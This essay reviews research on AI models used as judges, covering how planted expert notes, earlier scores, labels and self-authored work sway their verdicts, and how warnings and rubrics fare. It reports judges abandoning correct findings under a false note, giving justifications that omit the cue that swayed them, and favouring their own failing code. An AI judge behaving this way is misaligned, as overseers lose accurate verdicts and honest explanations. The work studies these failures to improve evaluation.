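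The October experiments also included suggestions from a user who admitted to knowing nothing about the topic. Gemma-2-2b, a very small model, chose an option 71% of the time when this user suggested it, compared with 14% without a cue. A person relying on the confidence heuristic would have ignored the suggestion. The model's behaviour looks more like a response to the mention of an option than trust in the speaker.

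### Explanations that leave out the cue

A judge's stated reasons may not help us find the cause, because they can omit the cue that swayed it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash compare 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached invented labels about when each text was written or who had written it, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first of two explanations 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but only 42% of the time when the dates were reversed, so at least 30 of its 100 verdicts must have depended on the labels. Neither judge ever mentioned a label when justifying its verdicts, instead praising qualities such as clarity and completeness.

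A judge might reasonably prefer a recent explanation of a scientific question, so the shift isn't necessarily an error. It is harder to defend for short stories, where GPT-4o's preference still moved by 16 percentage points. It is less surprising that the judges didn't mention the label in their reasons. They had to give a verdict before a brief reason, so the reason came too late to guide the verdict, and it could be plausible without mentioning the label.

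Other judges did sometimes mention a cue. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations for the factual pairs, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 percentage points. With stories, they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of cases, and their verdicts still shifted. Whether judges acknowledge a cue also depends on the kind of cue. *Justice or Prejudice?* reports that judges openly favoured answers with citations but did not acknowledge being influenced by a claim that an answer had been revised.

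People also leave out things that influenced them when they explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings without knowing that all four were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by thinking of a plausible cause, as an observer would, rather than by introspecting on the real one.

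The resemblance is close, but it doesn't show whether judges inherited the habit. Human reviews usually justify a preference by the quality of the work, so a model that had learned to write like a reviewer would cite quality too, regardless of what had determined its verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues also didn't ask their judges directly whether the labels had mattered, so we don't know whether the judges would have denied it as the shoppers did.

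### Human bias or correlated features

The strongest evidence that judges inherit their reliance on cues from people comes from human ratings. People overlook more errors in assertive text and tend to choose longer answers, and reward models learn from their choices. Models have shown the same preference for length, and researchers have seen training amplify it. The evidence is less complete for assertiveness, because Hosking and colleagues studied human raters and the text that models write, but not how models grade. Later training can also undo what models learned from the ratings, which may be why the newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding.

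The evidence about pretraining supports inheritance less than it first appears to. Itzhak and colleagues showed that the pretrained model helps determine which biases appear, but not that those biases match human ones, and OLMo's results suggest that some don't. It is also hard to explain as copies of human judgement the reward models that favour features people slightly dislike and the judge that marked down praised answers. These cases fit better with a system that learns whatever features accompany reward or approval in its training data, including some with no human equivalent.

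This second explanation could fit almost any bias after the fact. It is more convincing when researchers find the relevant pattern in the training data, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did. It doesn't exclude inheritance, because human prejudice is one of the patterns a learner can pick up from ratings.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If judges learned their preference for confident text from raters, developers could reduce it by giving the raters reference answers or more time to check facts. But a reward model could become biased even if raters never made a mistake. If the models that write the best answers also write most confidently, confident answers will win more often because they are better, and a reward model may learn to reward the tone.

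## Whether checking, warnings and rubrics remove the effect

Brown and colleagues tested AI judges that could check the work themselves, and found that a false note about an expert's opinion still overturned many of their correct verdicts. Developers increasingly give judges tools for checking because a judge that relies on what it is told when it can't see the work should rely on it less once it can.

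### Judges that could look for themselves

Two of the judges were Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and two were open-weight models (Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B). Each read the agent's full trajectory and could use tools to check the result, for example by running code, querying a database or fetching web pages. All four had instructions to investigate before giving a verdict. Each judge graded about 980 runs from five datasets, which covered database tasks, file tasks, web research, command-line work and repairs to real software. The note contained an expert's confident verdict, which was always the opposite of the verdict the judge had given without the note.

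| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |

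Brown and colleagues' headline figure of 40% matches the average for Opus when each dataset counts equally. Individual results varied widely, with Qwen losing 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on the database tasks and Sonnet losing only 10 of 393 on the software repairs. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it, so a developer who chose a judge by its ordinary accuracy would have picked the one the note affected most.

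Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may resist the note better when they can run a decisive test, as they can with software repairs. The results for Sonnet and Qwen fit this, but Opus and GPT-OSS each lost more than a third of their correct verdicts on the repairs. Sonnet had also made the repairs it was grading, so its verdicts may have held steady because it favoured its own work.

The expert's note overturned 31% of correct verdicts on average across judges and datasets. A much weaker note, from someone who claimed no expertise and admitted they had barely looked at the run, overturned 11%, though some of that may be the judges' ordinary inconsistency.

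### What made the note persuasive

Brown and colleagues tested which features of the note mattered. They gave Sonnet 138 failed runs and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which errors each run contained. They then added a note about the errors and measured how many of the previously unmarked errors Sonnet now marked.

When the note asserted that the errors were present, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the remaining ones, compared with 22% to 24% when the note only asked it to check for them. The most confident version of one note also had a larger effect (62%) than the most tentative version (22%). The confidence heuristic predicts this pattern, although here the confidence was expressed by a third party commenting on the work, not by the agent that did it.

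The effect was 80% when the claim came from an expert in the field, 62% when it had no source, 54% when it came from an automated checker and 38% when it came from another AI judge. An expert source therefore increased the effect, but most of the effect occurred without one, and claims from machines were less persuasive than claims with no source. The smaller differences may be due to phrasing, because a differently worded assertion from an expert had an effect of 65% instead of 80% in another comparison.

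On four of the five datasets, the note was also more effective when it claimed that a run had failed. On the database tasks, claims of failure overturned 61% of correct passes, while claims of success overturned 34% of correct fails. The corresponding figures were 50% and 18% for the file tasks, 53% and 14% for web research, and 28% and 5% for the terminal tasks. The software repairs reversed the pattern, at 21% and 36%. Truth bias doesn't explain the difference, because it would incline a judge to believe both kinds of note. Perhaps it is easier to find a fault in good work than to find a missing result in bad work. Brown and colleagues point out that the records of software repairs often included tests that the agent had passed, which would have given a judge some grounds for approving a failed run.

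### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

A panel of three AI models compared each harmful flip with the same judge's work on the same run without the note, then classified the flip as one of three kinds of error.

In under-investigation, the judge stops looking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own 12-row table and analysed that instead. Without a note that the work was finished, the judge found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it stopped at the agent's table and rated the work 95% complete.

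Hallucination means the judge invents support for the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, but then speculated that the official check would look in a different folder, and failed the run.

In over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. One agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted all 200 and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but still marked the run as a failure because the expert had said it failed.

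Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. The open-weight judges' errors were spread more evenly. A panel of AI models had classified the flips, so Brown and colleagues also had three people classify 97 of them without seeing the panel's answers. The people attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel attributed more of the 97 to hallucination (27%), but over-trust was the most common error in both classifications.

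The more turns the Claude judges spent investigating, the more often the note changed their correct verdicts, with correlations of .21 for Opus and .23 for Sonnet. The correlations were negative for the open-weight judges, at −.27 for GPT-OSS and −.12 for Qwen. All four are weak, and they don't show that checking caused the errors, because Brown and colleagues did not control how long the judges worked. A Claude judge may have taken more turns because the run was ambiguous, or because it was trying to reconcile the note with what it had found.

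### Whether this is confirmation bias

Brown and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias. Nickerson's (1998) review of the psychological research, *Confirmation Bias*, defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or "a hypothesis in hand". People usually do this without realising it, and they tend to defend a position once they have taken it. Nickerson adds that someone trying to disprove another person's hypothesis may also show the bias, but in favour of their own belief that the hypothesis is false.

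A judge that had found all 200 records dropped its conclusion and accepted the expert's opinion. By this account, it should have kept its conclusion and explained the opinion away. Deference is a better name for this error, which was the most common one among the Claude judges.

Confirmation bias describes some of the other errors fairly well, because the judge saw the note before it began and could have adopted the expert's verdict as a hypothesis. The judge that stopped at the 12-row table searched less thoroughly once it expected success. Some of the cases that Brown and colleagues count as over-trust also fit. For example, an agent listing a museum's instruments called one a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, which is a kind of huqin. Without the note, the judge considered this a minor inaccuracy and passed the run, but with the note it found the same facts, called the identification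 incorrect and failed the run. The judge interpreted the evidence in favour of a hypothesis, and the 67–75% figure doesn't distinguish this from simply surrendering to the note.

Overall, the experiment with the list of errors supports deference more than confirmation bias. Asking a judge to check for an error gives it a hypothesis to test, and in the best-known experiments people need only a hypothesis to show confirmation bias. But asking had, on average, less than half the effect of asserting that the error was there.

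"Deference to authority" would be too narrow a name for this effect, since claims without a source also had an effect. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a similar reliance on a source that expressed no opinion about the work. Their judges had to notice when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges could see both standards' titles, dates and abstracts, and sometimes a record of which standards were still in force. For 24 of the outdated citations, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, which then listed the old standard as current. Without the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors, but with the faulty record it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

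The judges in that experiment had no expert to obey. They relied on a kind of record that is usually correct and gave the texts too little weight, which fits the view that judges take a generally sensible trust too far. Even when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement, the judges caught fewer errors than they did from the texts alone.

A judge can also disregard its own findings when no note or record misleads it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When the evidence conflicted, the right answer was to say so, but the judges sometimes ruled for one side. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 of these errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33. This is a milder error than reversing a sound conclusion, but it suggests that part of what looks like deference may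 be a more general failure to make the verdict follow from the evidence.

### What a warning gains and loses

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. One was a single line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. Another was a checklist requiring it to cite specific evidence for each requirement. The third was a page of grading advice they had drawn from the judge's past mistakes. The last was a second pass, without tools, that overturned any "fail" verdict that didn't cite a specific fault.

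The first two columns of figures in the table below come from their experiment. The last two apply those rates to an imaginary judge that grades 80 of 100 runs correctly when it sees no note.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Right out of 100 if the note always opposes the judge | Right out of 100 if the reviewer is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 71.6 | 84.0 |
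| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | 78.4 | 81.8 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 71.0 | 82.1 |
| Distilled advice | 8% | 13% | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| Second pass on "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | 73.0 | 83.9 |

With no remedy, the note overturns 18% of the judge's 80 correct verdicts, a loss of 14.4, and corrects 30% of its 20 wrong ones, a gain of 6. The judge is then right on 71.6 runs, a net loss of 8.4. With the warning, it loses 4 correct verdicts and gains 2.4, which leaves 78.4 and reduces the net loss to 1.6.

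However, this calculation depends on which notes the experiment used. Each note contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was right exactly when that verdict was wrong. For the imaginary judge, the notes would be right on only 20 runs out of 100, and few organisations would keep a reviewer with that record. Brown and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figures which count both kinds of flip show what a stale or mistaken note would do in practice, but a real note would often agree with the judge.

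Suppose instead that the reviewer is right 90% of the time, whether or not the judge is. The reviewer will then contradict 8 of the judge's correct verdicts and 18 of its wrong ones. If the flip rates stay the same and the judge keeps its verdict whenever the reviewer agrees, the notes raise its score from 80 to 84.0 without any remedy but only to 81.8 with the warning. A judge with no information except the two verdicts should side with this reviewer whenever they disagree, since the reviewer would be right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. On these assumptions, the warning helps only if the reviewer is right less than about 74% of the time.

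The warning made Sonnet much more reluctant to follow any note, but only slightly better at telling correct notes from false ones. If we count following a correct note as a hit and following a false one as a false alarm, Sonnet's criterion rose from 0.72 to 1.41, while its sensitivity rose only from 0.39 to 0.47. The trust view predicts this result for a general warning.

Some of the lost corrections weren't worth keeping. Across the four judges, only about a third of helpful flips came from better investigation. In one of these, a website had blocked the judge. After reading the note, the judge found an archived copy of the page, which showed that the agent's claim was false. In another 29% of helpful flips, the judge gave in to a note that happened to be right. If the warning mostly prevented flips of this second kind, it made the judge somewhat less accurate but no worse at investigating.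 Brown and colleagues don't report which kind it prevented.

They also caution that they wrote the warning and the distilled advice knowing what sort of note the judge would face, so a developer who had to guess might do worse. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the 18% in this test is higher than the 11% that Sonnet's total counts imply. The two analyses apparently combined the results differently.

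Warnings involved a similar trade-off in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Telling the judges that the record was incomplete, or labelling its entry as an unverified note, led Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude to catch most of the errors they had been missing, though Claude's improvement was too small to rule out chance. The judges that caught these errors again also went back to raising false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. They were relying on the texts again, and made the same mistakes as when they had only the texts.

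### Earlier scores and labels

A judge may see an earlier score without anyone intending to influence it, for example when an AI system resubmits a revised answer and the previous score is still in the judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports an experiment in which eight judges scored 20 answers of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores on average, by 0.03 to 0.71 points. The share of answers accepted fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

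"Anchoring" is only a partial match. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, a higher number led to higher estimates. When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as an earlier score of 3.9 did. The judge seemed to react to the presence of an earlier score and not to its size. On a summary, the size did matter, and the new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the judge could have taken any of them as a sign that someone had already rejected the answer. Only a test that also includes high earlier scores could show whether an earlier score can raise the new one as well as lower it.

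The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1: asking it to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring, and telling it to disregard earlier scores and other information about revisions. They used the summary and 219 messages from a commercial system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had assigned each message to one of three categories, and the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong category as the earlier label.

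| Instruction | Summary: score without and with an earlier score | Messages: accuracy without and with a wrong label | Correct verdicts changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.25, 3.82 | 76.3%, 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Analyse step by step | 4.46, 3.83 | 68.0%, 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Disregard earlier verdicts | 4.50, 4.04 | 74.4%, 74.4% | 4.3% |

The warning worked well with the messages. With the summary, the warning made the size of the earlier score irrelevant, but the score still fell by 0.46 points, about as much as with no added instruction (0.43). Step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points. The same warning to the same model can succeed on one task and fail on another, though one summary is very little evidence about scoring in general.

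An earlier label also made the judge worse at correcting mistakes. On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when it wasn't shown the old label and 11.3% when it was. With the warning, those rates were 29.7% and 22.5%, and with step-by-step analysis they were 36.9% and 22.5%. Each instruction doubled the number of corrections GPT-4.1 made when shown the wrong label, but it still made fewer than when the label was hidden.

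The researchers conclude that the most direct safeguard is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt when they are irrelevant. The scores in the main experiment were random, so removing them would lose no information. An earlier verdict from a competent reviewer can be useful evidence, as the calculation with the 90% reviewer shows.

### Rubrics, committees and withheld reasoning

A rubric divides a grade into separate criteria that the work either meets or doesn't, which should leave less room for a general impression to affect the result. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether a rubric stops judges from favouring their own work. It uses criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether a piece of code passes a particular test.

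On the coding criteria, most of the 12 judges were more likely to pass a failure when it was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. That ratio overstates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly. On the instruction-following criteria, nearly all the judges favoured their own work, but the effect was usually small and was statistically clear for only two.

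The coding result may come from repeated misunderstanding rather than favouritism. A model that writes faulty code because it misunderstands a problem is likely to misunderstand it again when grading the code. If that explains the result, the judge isn't responding to a cue, and a clearer rubric wouldn't help because the judge would apply it with the same misunderstanding. A judge that tends to misunderstand different things might do better. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced self-preference on the instruction-following criteria but didn't eliminate it.

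Judges showed much less self-preference when using rubrics than when choosing between two answers, but rubrics had no clear advantage over asking for a single score. There is less evidence on whether rubrics protect against other cues. Brown and colleagues' evidence checklist, which is much like a rubric that the judge writes for itself, hardly reduced harmful flips. In Tapwal and colleagues' experiment, an assertive tone still swayed judges that first considered four criteria.

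Developers could also hide the agent's reasoning text from the judge, but *Gaming the Judge* reports that this lowered the share of real successes that several judges recognised, by up to 13 percentage points.

### Whether remedies for people work on judges

If the comparison with human judgement is useful, remedies that work on people should be a good guide to what will work on AI judges. One of the best known is to consider the opposite. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested it on people's tendency to interpret new evidence on social issues to suit their own views, and on their tendency to test an impression of someone's personality by looking for signs that it is right. In both experiments, getting people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The strategy also works against anchoring, as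 Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found when experts who listed arguments against a suggested number were less influenced by it.

Similar strategies have helped language models on a task much like the human one. In a classic experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "consecutive even numbers" and proposed only sets that fitted, such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so these sets fitted it too and couldn't show that the guess was wrong. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models a version of this task with a variety of rules. The models also mostly proposed sets that fitted their current guess, and those that did so less tended to find the rule more often.

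Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for this task. They asked the model either to propose a set with some property opposite to that of the last one, or to look for two complementary rules at once. They report that the remedies raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but according to their detailed results, those averages cover only the six models that reasoned at length before answering. For the other five, success averaged 19% without a remedy, 25% when the model looked for opposites and 13% when it looked for two rules. A remedy developed for people can therefore help some models and hinder others, even when the task is nearly the same.

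The human research was a poor guide to which remedies would work for AI judges. In people, appeals to be fair and unbiased helped less than considering the opposite. The one-line warning to reach an independent conclusion resembles those appeals, while the evidence checklist resembles considering the opposite because it gives the judge a specific procedure for looking beyond its first impression. Based on the human experiments, one would probably have expected the checklist to work better, but it reduced harmful flips by only 2 percentage points, while the warning reduced them by 13.

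These remedies match only loosely, however. The warning named the source of the problem, unlike an appeal to be fair, and neither Brown and colleagues nor the anchoring researchers asked a judge to argue against the earlier verdict. The human research does fit one result from the anchoring study. People who have a reason to be accurate still anchor, and analysing the summary more carefully didn't remove the effect in GPT-4.1.

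Asking people to consider the opposite helps when they have overlooked the case against what they believe. It might add nothing for a judge that has counted all 200 records and written that the evidence indicates success, because that judge has already made the case against the expert's note. A developer could instead record the judge's verdict before showing it the note, then require new evidence for any change. This would still allow corrections like the one from the archived web page, but the judge couldn't change its verdict on the expert's word alone.
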